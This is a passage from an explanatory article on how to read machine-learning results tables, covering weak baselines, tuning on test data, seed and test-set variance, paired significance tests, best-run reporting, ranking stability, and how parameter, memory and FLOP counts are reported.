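The likely causes are the test settings: the prompt format, the answer extraction method, the temperature, the reply length limit and the lack of solved examples. A model will then seem to have improved at reasoning when it has only learned to put its answer where the scoring program looks for it.

One of the seven papers reported that training with random rewards raised a model's score on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, by 21.4 points, compared with 28.8 points for training with rewards for correct answers. The paper put the model's score before this training at about 49%, but a standardised evaluation put it at about 64%. Most of the gain from random rewards could therefore come from the paper's low starting score.

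The check does not prove this, because better test settings might also have raised the trained model's score. Testing both versions in the same way would settle the question, but as far as Chandak and colleagues knew, the papers' trained models were not public. *Mirage or Method?* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) later linked the conflicting conclusions in this area to how well the original model already suits the task.

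### Speed measured against slow alternatives

A baseline can also be too slow. Engineers have used numerical methods for decades to solve partial differential equations, which describe, for example, how air or water flows. Many papers now propose neural networks that find approximate solutions faster. *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning* (McGreivy and Hakim, 2024) reviewed 76 articles that claimed to beat a standard method on problems related to fluids, and concluded that 60 (79%) had used a weak baseline.

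They judged each article by two rules. The comparison must be at equal accuracy or equal running time, and the standard method must be efficient for that equation. The first rule is necessary because a standard method can also run many times faster by giving a less accurate answer, for example by using a coarser grid.

McGreivy and Hakim repeated ten of the comparisons with stronger baselines, and the standard method did better in seven. The speed-up reported in the most cited article fell from up to 1,000 times to 7 times. In the second most cited article, the network went from 24 times faster than the baseline to 10 times slower.

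The 79% figure depends on the reviewers' judgement of which methods are efficient, though they gave articles the benefit of the doubt when they were unsure. The ten repeated comparisons were mostly from highly cited articles on fairly simple problems, so seven out of ten is not an estimate for the whole field. The review covers only fluid-related equations.

The rule of equal accuracy is also useful for other tables. Model B takes 9 milliseconds per leaf photograph and model C takes 6. If B could run in 6 milliseconds on smaller photographs without losing accuracy, C would no longer be faster.

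### How often graph papers understate a baseline

In November 2026, Ritzert presented a graph-learning leaderboard with results from 885 papers, which can be used to look for weak baselines across the field. For each baseline, Ritzert checked whether another paper had already published a significantly better score for the same method on the same dataset. This was true of at least one baseline in 67.1% of the papers analysed.

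What counts as "significantly better" depends on the information in the two papers:

- If both give a standard deviation (a measure of how much repeated runs vary), Ritzert applies Welch's t-test, a standard test for the difference between two averages, at the 5% level.
- If only one does, the other score must lie outside the 95% confidence interval around that paper's average.
- If neither does, any difference counts as significant, however small.

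Where a paper does not state the number of runs, Ritzert assumes four.

The 67.1% is the share of papers with at least one baseline result flagged as weak. Of the individual results, 16.8% were flagged. Ritzert did not correct for the number of tests, which matters for the larger figure. If a paper had 20 baseline results and each had a 2.5% chance of being wrongly flagged, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.975²⁰, or about 40%. Comparing each result with the best earlier score also makes false alarms more likely, because the best of several scores is partly due to luck.

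Some of the flagged results may not be comparable, because the leaderboard can mix evaluation protocols. The leaderboard also treats "GCN" and "GCN (tuned)" as the same method, and relies on authors to rename substantially changed versions. On the other hand, the extraction program found only 63.9% of the valid results in a test on ten papers, so it probably missed some better earlier scores. I would not read the 67.1% as a precise rate, but weak baselines are clearly common in this field.

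Ritzert also measured how much the understated scores matter. Suppose one paper reports 80% for a baseline, another reports 84% for the same baseline, and the best score of any method is 86%. Using the higher baseline score closes 4 points of the 6-point gap. In 38.5% of the understated cases, using the higher score closed at least half of the gap.

The most striking example is Peptides-struct, a dataset of small protein-like molecules. The paper that introduced it reported a low score for GCN, a simple graph network. After other researchers retrained GCN properly, it ranked first. Until then, the improvement from transformers on the group of datasets that includes Peptides-struct had looked larger than it was.

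### Simple baselines against language models

Authors may also leave out a simple method that would have done well. Podstawski tested for this in graph methods based on large language models. The study ran four baselines that need little compute on 24 tasks, using the data splits from three recent papers.

The best of the four overall was Correct and Smooth, which starts with the predictions of a simple classifier based on word frequencies. It then uses the classifier's errors on the training points to spread corrections along the links, assuming that linked points tend to have similar errors. Finally, it makes the predictions for linked points more alike.

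Podstawski ran 50 tuning trials for each baseline and chose the best trial using only validation data. The gap, in percentage points, is the highest score that the original paper reported for any method based on a language model minus the baseline's score.

| Baseline | Uses the links | Median gap | Within 3 points or better (of 24 tasks) | Significantly worse (of 22) | Significantly better (of 22) |
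|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word frequencies | No | 5.5 | 3 | 17 | 1 |
| Word frequencies spread along links | Yes | 3.0 | 12 | 16 | 0 |
| Correct and Smooth | Yes | 2.3 | 15 | 12 | 1 |
| Text embeddings and a small network | No | 2.8 | 12 | 10 | 1 |

Two tasks could not be tested for significance because the original paper gave no measure of variation. Unlike Ritzert, Podstawski corrected for the number of tests.

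The language-model methods were significantly better than Correct and Smooth on 12 of the 22 testable tasks, so a good part of their reported gains remains. They led by almost 11 points on Reddit posts, but Correct and Smooth led by 3.5 points on a dataset of Amazon products. On the nine tasks without a significant difference, there may still be a real difference that was too small to detect with so few runs.

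Podstawski ran 50 tuning trials for each baseline but did not rerun the language-model methods, so tuning effort is matched only among the baselines. Even that match is imperfect, because the same number of trials covered ten settings for Correct and Smooth but six for word frequencies alone. The comparison was also demanding for the baselines, since each was compared with the best of several methods on the test data.

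The application determines whether a median gain of 2.3 points justifies the much greater computation a language model needs. Readers can weigh this trade-off only if the table includes a baseline that needs little computation. Ritzert's data suggest that the simplest baselines deserve more attention. On Cornell, a small set of linked web pages, the best published result for a plain network that ignores the links beats every more complex method in 57.3% of the papers that use the dataset.

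### Choosing settings on the test data

More tuning also does more harm when researchers choose the settings by their test scores. Suppose C saves the network after every epoch, scores each version on the 1,000 test photographs and reports the best. Part of that version's score will probably come from suiting those particular photographs, so it is likely to do slightly worse on new ones. Musgrave and colleagues found that most metric-learning papers had no validation set and did roughly this.

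Podstawski found a similar procedure in the code of LLM4HeG, one of the three graph papers. The code tries several learning rates and values of weight decay (a setting that keeps the parameters small), then selects the combination with the highest average test accuracy. Podstawski rebuilt this step for three simpler networks on five datasets. Choosing on test data rather than validation data raised accuracy by 0.30 points on average and by 0.91 at most.

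These effects are small compared with the 4 points that ResNet-50 gained from a new training recipe, but an effect of 0.3 points is as large as model C's entire lead over the rerun version of B. The figures may not apply to LLM4HeG, which is a more complex system. The inflation usually grows with the number of options tried and is larger for small test sets.

Choosing a model's saved version by test accuracy can also favour the baselines. Podstawski found a script in another graph study's released code that chose the baselines' saved versions this way, which would make the baselines look better. It is unclear whether the published scores came from that script.

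In object detection, researchers often tune their models on COCO's validation set and report the final results on it too, so those results are not an independent test. Robinson and colleagues evaluated thousands of configurations of RF-DETR on a validation set, and their COCO results are for COCO's validation set. RF-DETR's lead may still be real, especially as it also did well on the test sets of a second benchmark of 100 datasets.

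The ImageNet organisers never released the labels of the dataset's 100,000 test images, so papers report accuracy on the 50,000 validation images. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023) note in their textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* that this makes the evaluation less trustworthy.

Wightman and colleagues also had to use these images and took precautions. They tried only a coarse range of settings, used the network from the end of training instead of the best saved version, and checked their results on ImageNet-V2, a newer set of 10,000 images. Their three recipes ranked in the same order there, with accuracies of 68.7% for A1, 67.9% for A2 and 66.1% for A3. Another option is to set aside some of the training images for tuning and use the official validation images only for the final score.

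## Telling a real difference from chance

Model C's lead of 1.1 points over B amounts to 11 photographs out of 1,000. Even with matching data, equally careful training and the same scoring code, a lead that small could be due to chance. B might have done better on a different 1,000 photographs, and training with another random seed might have produced a better B or a worse C.

### The test images and the training seed

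Eve, Varoquaux and Moreau (2026), in *Crossing the Validation Crisis*, split the variance of a test score into two parts:

variance of the score = evaluation noise + training instability

Evaluation noise is how much one fixed model's score would vary across different test sets of the same size. Training instability is how much a model's accuracy on the whole population varies from one training run to the next. Someone who claims only that one trained model beats another can ignore training instability, but a claim about architectures has to allow for both. Most error bars cover only one of these sources of variation.

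| What the error bar shows | Covers the choice of test examples | Covers the training seed |
|---|---|---|
| Standard error calculated from the number of test examples | Yes | No |
| Spread over several seeds on one test set | No | Yes |
| Spread over repeated random splits | Partly | Yes, if the seed changes too |
| Spread over repeated answers from one trained language model | No | No |

Repeated splits capture only part of the variation due to the choice of test examples, because they all draw on the same pool of data. Dividing the standard deviation over five splits by √5 therefore underestimates the standard error. If each test part holds a fifth of the data, the correct value is about 1.5 times as large, according to a common approximation that Eve and colleagues discuss. They still recommend repeated splits. In their experiments on real data, using 20 splits reduced evaluation noise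 by as much as a test set up to 11 times larger would have.

The last row of the table is easy to misread. *Projected Distillation* (2026), a study of training language models, reports that variation from the training seed was about fifty times as large as the other kind of seed variation it measured. An error bar from repeated answers shows only that the same trained model would get a similar score again.

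It is harder to say whether the test images or the training seed affects measured accuracy more. In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, Jordan (2023) trained the same network 60,000 times on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images with 10,000 for testing. Accuracy averaged 94.42% with a standard deviation of 0.15 points, and the best run scored 1.4 points higher than the worst.

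Jordan then divided the test images into two halves. The quarter of runs that did best on the first half were only 0.02 points better than average on the second. These networks had, by chance, got more of the borderline images in the first half right, but were hardly any better in general. Jordan estimates that the variance of true accuracy was about 20 times smaller than the variance of accuracy on the test set.

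An error bar of ±0.15 points from those runs would still be too narrow for a claim about accuracy on new images. The standard error from the choice of 10,000 test images is 0.23 points at this accuracy, and more runs on the same test images would not reveal it.

Variation between training runs matters more in some other cases. Jordan found real differences between runs of BERT-Large, a language model whose fine-tuning can be unstable. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), the variation between training runs was about twice the usual error bar of ±3.4 points for a test of 1,000 questions.

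### One lead, with and without the individual answers

Suppose a smaller leaf test set has 500 photographs. An older model gets 450 right (90%) and a newer one gets 455 right (91%). A reader who has only the printed scores can treat them as independent and calculate the standard error of the difference:

SE = √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂) = √(0.90 × 0.10/500 + 0.91 × 0.09/500) = 0.0185

The standard error of the difference is about 1.9 points. At the usual 5% level, a difference is significant if it is at least 1.96 times its standard error, which here is 3.6 points. The 1-point lead is far below that, so it is not significant.

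Someone who has both models' answers can do better by comparing them photograph by photograph.

| | Newer model right | Newer model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Older model right | 440 | 10 |
| Older model wrong | 15 | 35 |

The models differ on only 25 photographs. Let b = 15 be the number that only the newer model gets right, and c = 10 the number that only the older one does. The paired standard error is

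SE = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n = √(25 − 0.05) / 500 = 0.0100

or 1.0 point, about half the earlier figure. The two models find many of the same photographs easy or hard, and that shared part cancels when we subtract one score from the other.

McNemar's test uses the same two counts:

(b − c)² / (b + c) = 5² / 25 = 1

The test statistic is below 3.84, the threshold at the 5% level, so the newer model's lead is not significant. If each of the 25 disagreements were a fair coin toss, a split of 15 to 10 or more uneven would occur 42% of the time. For a significant lead, the newer model would have to be right in 18 of the 25, which would put it 2.2 percentage points ahead. Each model's 95% interval would still extend more than 2 points either side of its accuracy, so the intervals would overlap. Overlapping intervals for two networks tested on the same chest X-rays therefore don't show that the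 networks are equally good.

Pairing also helps with language models. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) uses the example of HumanEval, which has 164 programming problems. For two models that each solve about half of them, the smallest significant difference is 11 points without pairing and 8 with it. Also averaging several answers per problem lowers it to between 2 and 4 points.

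### Why a copied score rules out the paired test

The paired test needs both b and c, but two published accuracies give only b − c, which is 5 in this example. With scores of 90% and 91%, the models might disagree on just five photographs, all of which the newer one gets right. McNemar's statistic would then be 5, above the threshold. With the same scores, they might instead never fail on the same photograph and disagree on 95, and the statistic would be 0.26, below the threshold.

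*What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?* (Jiang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) derives two limits for judging a lead from published scores. A lead below the first can't be significant, whichever answers each model got right, and a lead above the second must be. The limits are for a one-sided test, which checks only whether the newer model is better. If the older model scores 90% on 500 photographs, a lead of one or two photographs can never be significant, while a lead of 16, or 3.2 percentage points, always is.

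They applied the limits to gains over the previous best result on simulated robot tasks.

| Benchmark | Gains that must be significant (%) |
|---|---|
| LIBERO | 19.8 |
| SimplerEnv | 19.7 |
| RoboCasa | 53.3 |
| RoboTwin 2.0 | 73.7 |

Many of the other gains may be real, but the published scores aren't enough to show that they are. Real gains are easier to tell from chance on RoboCasa and RoboTwin 2.0, partly because fewer papers have reported results on them, so the scores are further apart.

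If the individual answers are missing, readers can estimate the paired standard error of the difference with a rule of thumb from Wang, based on comparisons of more than 100,000 pairs of language models. On many benchmarks, this error is close to the ordinary standard error of one model's score. For the leaf example, the rule gives 1.3 points, a little above the true 1.0. It is useful for a rough check, but leaf classifiers may agree with one another more or less than language models do.

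### Welch's test from published averages

Papers that average several training runs allow a different test. It requires the mean accuracy m, the standard deviation s and the number of runs k for each method. Welch's test divides the difference between the means by its standard error:

t = (m₁ − m₂) / √(s₁²/k₁ + s₂²/k₂)

The threshold for t depends on the degrees of freedom, ν:

ν = (s₁²/k₁ + s₂²/k₂)² / [(s₁²/k₁)²/(k₁ − 1) + (s₂²/k₂)²/(k₂ − 1)]

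Suppose the two leaf models average 90% and 91% over five runs each, both with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. Then t = 1/√(0.05 + 0.05) = 3.2, which exceeds the threshold of 2.3 for ν = 8, so the lead is significant.

However, all ten runs used the same 500 photographs. The result suggests that the newer method would do better again on those photographs with new seeds, but it does not account for the uncertainty from the choice of photographs. More runs would raise t without reducing that uncertainty.

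Podstawski acknowledges this gap for the graph datasets with fixed splits, where the test covers only the randomness of training. The spread between runs also matters. On the Actor dataset, a language-model method averaged 76.8% and a simple baseline 76.0%, and this 0.8-point difference was significant. On Cornell, the baseline was ahead by 3.1 points, but the difference was not significant because runs varied by 2 to 3 points, compared with less than one on Actor.

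The figure after the ± sign may be either the standard deviation, s, or the standard error of the mean, s/√k. In the leaf example, mistaking the standard error of 0.22 for the standard deviation would give t = 7.1 instead of 3.2. Podstawski found a smaller problem in two of the graph papers, whose code divided by k instead of k − 1 when calculating the standard deviation. With four runs, this makes the standard deviation 13% too small.

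Runs that differ only in their seed also don't show how much the choice of settings affects results. According to *We need to talk about random seeds* (2022), such runs represent a small and biased part of what an architecture can produce. Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, found that the data sample, the starting parameters and the choice of settings all affect results markedly. Varying more of these brought a smaller experiment closer to the ideal one, with about a fiftieth of the computation.

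### Reporting the best run

Some papers report the best of several runs instead of the average. If the scores follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the expected best of n runs is approximately

μ + σ × Φ⁻¹((n − 0.375)/(n + 0.25))

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. The table gives the expected gain for σ = 0.5 points.

| Number of runs | Expected best run minus the mean (points) |
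|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.4 |
| 5 | 0.6 |
| 10 | 0.8 |
| 50 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 1.3 |

Reporting the best test score from 50 equally good networks would give C an expected lead of 1.1 points over an identical model whose average score was reported. All 50 networks are trained with the same settings, so this lead would come from chance, whereas trying 50 different settings can produce a better model.

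Picard (2021), in *torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need*, trained a small network on CIFAR-10 with 10,000 random seeds. Accuracy averaged 90.02%, with a standard deviation of 0.23 points and a range of 89.01% to 90.83%. On ImageNet, accuracy varied by about 0.4 to 0.5 points across 50 seeds for each of three pretrained networks. Picard notes that computer vision researchers widely regard differences of this size as significant.

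Few researchers would try 10,000 seeds on purpose, but Picard worries that they do something similar without noticing, because each small change to a model also produces a new random outcome. Conferences then select again by accepting the papers with the best scores. Picard did not measure how often this happens.

The inflation also depends on the type of model. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026) measured it on 1,965 datasets. For random forests, which combine many randomly built decision trees, the best of 5 seeds was 0.012 AUROC above the average, and the best of 100 was 0.026 above. For logistic regression the gain was zero, because every seed gave the same model. A table of best runs would therefore favour random forests over logistic regression.

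*A Boo(n) for Evaluating Architecture Performance* (2018) points out that two "best" scores are not comparable if one team ran more experiments than the other. If papers reported the number of runs, readers could at least estimate the effect.

One defence of reporting the best of several runs is that users can also train a model several times and keep the best version. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021) argues that the method is then "train N times and keep the best", and that the best of N runs is only one result for that method. Judging it properly would require repeating the whole procedure. Users would also have to choose the version on validation data, and Jordan's experiment suggests that on CIFAR-10 this would barely improve accuracy on new images.

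### Claims of superiority in medical imaging

*False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?* (Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues, 2025) examines how often chance could explain a method's reported advantage over others. It covers 347 papers, 126 on classification and 221 on segmentation, from the 2023 meeting of MICCAI, a leading medical imaging conference. More than 80% of the papers claimed to outperform other methods, but only 13% of the classification papers and 10% of the segmentation papers tested for statistical significance.

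For each paper with enough information, the study calculated the probability that the second-ranked method was really at least as good as the first, which it calls the probability of a false claim. This can't exceed 50%, because the first method scored higher.

The classification formula resembles McNemar's test. If n is the number of test images, p_A and p_B are the two accuracies and a is the share of images that both methods get right, then the numbers that only one method gets right are

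x₁ = n(p_A − a) and x₂ = n(p_B − a)

Christodoulou and colleagues took a Bayesian approach, first treating all possible true shares as equally likely and then updating this assumption with the counts. They drew many pairs of true shares from the updated distribution and counted how often the second method was equal or better.

The probability of a false claim depends strongly on the agreement a. In the leaf example, both models are right on 88% of the photographs, and the probability is about 16%. With the same accuracies and the lowest possible agreement, 81%, it would be about 30%. For segmentation, the correlation between the two methods' scores on the same images takes the place of a.

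| | Classification | Segmentation |
|---|---|---|
| Papers with enough information | 43 | 131 |
| Probability of a false claim above 5% | 86% of papers | 53% of papers |
| Probability of a false claim above 30% | 58% of papers | 25% of papers |

Even when a claim has a 30% probability of being false, the first method is more likely to be better than not, so these figures do not mean that 86% of the classification claims are false. But the evidence is weak for a claim that most papers present as established.

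Segmentation did better despite its smaller test sets, with a median of 62 images compared with 500, because each image's score is based on many pixels instead of a single right or wrong answer. The median lead was 0.01 in both groups. Simulations indicated that telling a 0.01 lead in accuracy from chance requires at least 4,000 test images, or 8 times the median. For segmentation, it requires about 620 images, or 10 times the median.

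The main limitation is that the papers did not report agreement, so Christodoulou and colleagues estimated it from other data. For classification, they ran five architectures on 12 medical tasks and used the median agreement, 0.67. For segmentation, they used the results of 19 methods from an earlier competition. Their conclusions held when they repeated the analysis with lower and higher agreement values.

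The classification estimate may still be too pessimistic. Two methods with accuracies of 90% and 91% must both be right on at least 81% of images, so an agreement of 0.67 is impossible. When the two accuracies average more than 83.5%, the study used the lowest possible value (0.81 in this example), which assumes that the methods never misclassify the same image. In practice, some images are probably hard for both. Repeating the analysis with an agreement of 0.83 reduces this problem but does not remove it for the most accurate methods. On the other hand, the calculation ignores the training seed, which would add uncertainty.

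The required test size depends on agreement too. A lead Δ reaches the threshold of McNemar's test at about

n = 3.84 × d / Δ²

images, where d is the share on which exactly one model is right. In the leaf example d is 5%, so a lead of 1 point would need about 1,900 photographs. If the models disagreed on 15%, it would need about 5,800.

### Averages over several tasks

Many papers rank models by their average over several datasets, so the choice of datasets becomes a third source of chance. Oh's three tests for such averages use the new model's lead on each dataset. The average lead divided by its standard deviation across datasets (the effect size) should exceed 0.2. The new model should also win on more than 60% of the datasets, and its average lead should disappear only if more than a fifth of the datasets are removed.

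Suppose a new model beats the earlier published results by 8 points on one dataset but trails them by 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 1 points on four others. Its average is 1 point higher, and it passes the first test with an effect size of 0.26. It fails the other two tests because it wins on only one dataset and loses its lead when that dataset is removed.

Oh calls a pair of models fragile if the pair fails at least one test. More than half of all pairs were fragile, and the share depended partly on the metric. For the same time-series models and datasets, 62% of pairs were fragile under average absolute error and 75% under average squared error, which gives large errors more weight.

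A fragile lead can still be statistically significant. On the leaderboard for MMLU, which covers 57 exam subjects, 75% of model pairs differed significantly in a standard test across subjects, yet 39% were fragile. The share of fragile pairs was highest among the top ten models, and the top two were 0.0007 apart on a scale from 0 to 1.

Oh repeated the MMLU analysis with between 7 and 57 subjects and found similar failure rates throughout, so adding tasks did not solve the problem. Oh attributes this to similarities between the subjects, but the tests themselves also partly explain it. A model that truly wins on 55% of subjects will fail the win-rate test however many subjects there are, because more subjects only make the estimate of 55% more certain.

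Oh accepts that an average is often good enough for choosing a model and objects only to the broader claim that the model is state of the art. Bouthillier and colleagues recommend requiring a 75% probability that one method beats the other, which is stricter than Oh's 60% threshold.

### Are rankings more reliable than scores?

A common reply is that models keep their order even when their scores change, as the ImageNot experiment found for image classifiers. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) provides further evidence from testing existing models on newly collected images. On one version of the new test set, with five guesses allowed per image, the 13 leading models scored 0.5 to 1.0 points lower than before, and none moved by more than one place in the ranking.

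Freiesleben and Zezulka report the same pattern for LAIONet, another alternative to ImageNet, on which models' scores fell sharply but their ranking stayed the same. In language tasks, *Benchmark Transparency* (2024) found that changing the mix of test examples affected scores more than rankings.

In the ImageNet comparison, the order of the 13 models was stable, but the top two swapped places. Both had an original accuracy of 96.2%, and their new scores were 95.6% and 95.7%.

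*Knowledge Index of Noah's Ark* (2026), which presents an 899-question test for language models, reports similar results. It compares rankings mainly by Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. When the top ten models were ranked on random halves of the questions, tau with the full ranking averaged 0.89, so about 94% of model pairs kept their order. The leader stayed first in 94% of the samples. Some of this agreement is automatic because each half is part of the full test. Despite the agreement, the paper cautions that the test can't separate models less than about 2 points apart.

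Rankings of close competitors are much less stable from one dataset to another. *HARENA* (2026) tested models that recognise human activities from sensor data on 29 datasets. Among the 17 architectures that came within 5 points of the best on at least one dataset, the rankings on two randomly chosen datasets had a median tau of only 0.21. This means that about 60% of pairs of architectures were in the same order, compared with 50% by chance. Even rankings based on half of the 29 datasets were not stable.

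The ImageNet result is about new pictures collected to match the old ones, and the HARENA result is about entirely different datasets. A paper with one large test set can therefore give good evidence of how models rank on that kind of data. HARENA suggests that two or three datasets are too few to show that an architecture is better in general when its closest rival is 1 point behind.

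## Counting parameters, memory and operations

Model C has 8 million parameters regardless of the random seed, so a table's size column needs no error bars. Readers can still misread the column, because "size" may refer to any of five quantities.

| Measure | What it counts | What it helps to decide |
|---|---|---|
| All parameters | Every number set by training, in any part of the model | How much memory the weights need |
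| Trainable parameters | Only those that the latest training could change | How much storage each fine-tuned version adds |
| Active parameters | Only those that take part in processing one input | Roughly how much computation an input needs |
| File size | The stored parameters and anything else in the file | Whether users can download and store the model |
| Peak memory | The most memory in use at any moment of a run | Whether the model runs on a device at all |

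The memory a model's parameters take up is the number of parameters times the bytes per parameter. RF-DETR nano, the smallest version of the object detector by Robinson and colleagues, has 30.5 million parameters. They take up about 122 MB at 32 bits each, 61 MB at 16 bits and 30.5 MB at 8 bits, though lower precision can reduce accuracy. A model with fewer parameters can therefore have a larger file if it stores them at higher precision. Model C's 8 million parameters take up 32 MB at 32 bits, while model B's 11 million take up 11 MB at 8 bits.

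An architecture's parameter count also depends on the number of classes. Wightman and colleagues reported 25.6 million parameters for ResNet-50, but *Accuracy Is Not Enough* (Asare, Sagoe and Kissi, 2026), a comparison of classifiers for endoscopy images, reports 23.52 million. The difference comes from the final layer, which connects 2,048 values to each class. This layer has about 2.05 million parameters for ImageNet's 1,000 classes but only 16,392 for the endoscopy dataset's eight. *uTHCD-C* (2026), a benchmark for Tamil handwriting, avoids this confusion by stating that its counts include a final layer for 156 classes.

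Parameter counts differ much more when some leave out a frozen backbone, the pretrained network that linear probing does not change. With ViT-B/16 and eight classes, the new final layer has 768 × 8 + 8 = 6,152 trainable parameters, but running the model uses all 85.8 million parameters. *ResWAM* (2026), which compares models for controlling robots, counts the parameters in the released weight files and includes frozen image and text encoders, even those from outside projects.

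### Memory while running

A running model needs memory for its intermediate results as well as its weights. Asare and colleagues measured the extra memory that three classifiers used on an ordinary processor (CPU) while making predictions. The table also lists the size of the weights, calculated from the parameter counts.

| Model | Parameters (millions) | Weights at 32 bits (MB) | Extra memory, 1 image (MB) | Extra memory, 32 images (MB) |
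|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 23.5 | 94 | 43 | 445 |
| ViT-B/16 | 85.8 | 343 | 37 | 343 |
| MobileViT-S | 4.9 | 20 | 44 | 711 |

MobileViT-S needs the least total memory to process one image, about 64 MB compared with 137 MB for ResNet50 and 380 MB for ViT-B/16. It needs the most to process 32 images at once, about 731 MB, because its early layers produce large intermediate results for every image. Its small parameter count would therefore benefit a phone app that classifies one photograph at a time, but might not benefit a server that processes large batches.

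A smaller network can need more memory than a larger one with similar accuracy. *Design Automation for Fast, Lightweight, and Effective Deep Learning Models* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) cites a comparison of two image classifiers that both reach about 70% accuracy on ImageNet. MobileNetV2 is 4.6 times smaller than ResNet-18 but has 1.8 times the peak memory.

### The weights and operations of one layer

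The number of operations is a separate count. A convolution layer slides small filters over an image, or over the output of the previous layer, and multiplies the values under each filter by the filter's weights. Suppose a layer has filters of 3 by 3 positions, 64 input channels and 128 output channels. (A channel is one grid of values, such as the red part of a photograph.) Without bias terms, the number of weights is

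3 × 3 × 64 × 128 = 73,728

The layer uses all these weights at every position of its output. If the output is 56 by 56, the number of multiply-accumulate operations (MACs) is

73,728 × 56 × 56 = 231,211,008

or about 231 million. Each MAC is one multiplication and one addition, so the layer needs about 462 million FLOPs.

Doubling the height and width of the input also doubles those of the output, which quadruples the count to about 925 million MACs. The layer still has 73,728 weights. At 32 bits per value, the weights still take up 0.3 MB, while the output grows from 1.6 MB to 6.4 MB.

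A fully connected layer uses each weight only once per image. In the ImageNet version of ResNet-50, the final fully connected layer holds about 8% of the network's parameters but performs only about 0.05% of its MACs.

Vision transformers, such as ViT, cut the image into square patches and process each patch as a token. *The Efficiency Misnomer* (Dehghani, Arnab and colleagues, 2021) compares four versions of one transformer that differ only in patch size.

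| Model | Patch size (pixels) | Tokens | Parameters (millions) | Operations (billions) | Time per image (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/8 | 8 × 8 | 785 | 86.5 | 78.54 | 7.17 |
| ViT-B/16 | 16 × 16 | 197 | 86.6 | 17.63 | 1.30 |
| ViT-B/32 | 32 × 32 | 50 | 88.2 | 4.42 | 0.39 |
| ViT-B/64 | 64 × 64 | 17 | 95.3 | 0.93 | 0.11 |

The version with the most parameters is 65 times as fast as the one with the fewest because it uses larger patches. Larger patches need a larger first layer, but there are far fewer of them to process.

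### A false factor of two

The operations column in that table is headed "GFLOPs" (billions of FLOPs) in the original, but the numbers are almost certainly MACs. Asare and colleagues give 17.61 billion MACs for ViT-B/16 at the same image size. A rough calculation gives a similar figure, since applying about 86 million weights to each of 197 tokens takes about 17 billion multiplications. Counting additions separately would raise the figure to about 35 billion.

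*Compute and Energy Consumption Trends in Deep Learning Inference* (Desislavov, Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo, 2021) reports that computer vision papers commonly count a multiplication and its addition as one operation, a multiply-accumulate (MAC), while hardware makers count two. It therefore doubles the figures it takes from vision papers. *MAESTRO* (2025), on models for satellite images, is clearer than most because it counts MACs and states that it doubles them.

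Suppose models B and C both need 0.6 billion MACs per leaf photograph. If the paper on C reports this as "0.6 GFLOPs" and copies "1.2 GFLOPs" for B from a paper that counted the multiplication and addition in each MAC separately, C will appear to need half as much computation as B.

Robinson and colleagues counted 31.8 GFLOPs for the small version of the detector LW-DETR, whose published figure was 16.6. They suspect that the published figure was in MACs, each of which counts as two FLOPs. The ratio is 1.9 rather than exactly 2, so the two counts probably differ in some other detail too.

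A single study can mix the two conventions. In *FLOPs vs Real Work*, Barba Roque and Cruz (2026) tried to replicate an earlier study of computation and running time. The earlier study's formula for FLOPs includes the factor of two, but its code does not.

The factor of two also matters when comparing a model with a processor's rated speed. At 8 trillion FLOPs per second, the 35 billion FLOPs of ViT-B/16 take at least 4.4 milliseconds. Using the figure of 17.6 billion instead would halve that estimate.

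Counting software can also miss operations. *Mixture of Efficient Diffusion Experts Through Automatic Interval and Sub-Network Selection* (2024), a paper on image generators, found that an earlier team's counting tool, ptflops, had skipped part of the attention layers, which relate different positions to one another. The tool recognised only standard building blocks, and the team had written custom ones. Correcting the error raised the count from the published 99.8 billion MACs to 108.78 billion. Asare and colleagues also used ptflops and warn that their count for MobileViT-S may be too low for a similar reason.

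### Shared, pruned and unused parameters

A parameter count is a poor measure of computation if the model uses some parameters many times and others rarely or never. *LoopCTR* (2026), for example, describes a model that predicts whether users will click on an item and passes each input through the same layer repeatedly. Each pass after the first adds no parameters but adds a fixed amount of computation and time. A table that lists only parameter counts would show the same size for one pass and for three.

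Pruning causes the opposite problem. It is meant to remove weights that contribute little, but many methods only set them to zero. If 90% of C's 8 million weights were set to zero, its paper might report 0.8 million parameters, although an ordinary file would still store all 8 million. *BARTER* (2026) counted the parameters physically stored in exported models and found that four of the sparse training methods it compared (SET, SNFS, RigL and SRigL) still stored full-size arrays. Scattered zeros also reduce prediction time by a smaller proportion than they reduce the operation count, because current hardware handles dense arrays more efficiently.

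Two parameter counts for the same language model can differ by tens of millions, because some papers include the embedding table and others leave it out. This table stores a list of numbers for every word piece in the vocabulary. With 50,000 word pieces and 768 numbers for each, it has 38.4 million parameters. It adds almost no arithmetic, because the model only looks up the rows for the word pieces in its input.

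Dehghani and colleagues describe an unequal comparison that resulted from counting embeddings. ByT5 reads text one byte at a time, so it doesn't need a large vocabulary table. Its developers enlarged the rest of the network to match the parameter counts of ordinary models. This made ByT5 much slower, because the added parameters required far more computation than those in the vocabulary table they replaced.

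Mixture-of-experts models contain many blocks, called experts, and a small router that picks a few of them for each input. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from 2025, has about 117 billion parameters but uses only about 5.1 billion for each token. At 16 bits per parameter, the whole model would take about 234 GB and the active part about 10 GB. Having 10 GB of memory would not normally be enough to run the model, because the next token may need other experts. The total parameter count is therefore the right number for estimating memory, while the active count is better for estimating computation.

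The count must also include the router. *AxMoE* (2026) reports both static MACs, which cover all experts, and effective MACs, which cover the selected expert and the router. In one of its designs, a separate network selects the expert for each image and needs about 125.8 million MACs, about three times the 41.63 million needed by ResNet-20, an ordinary image network.

### Cost measures that rank models differently

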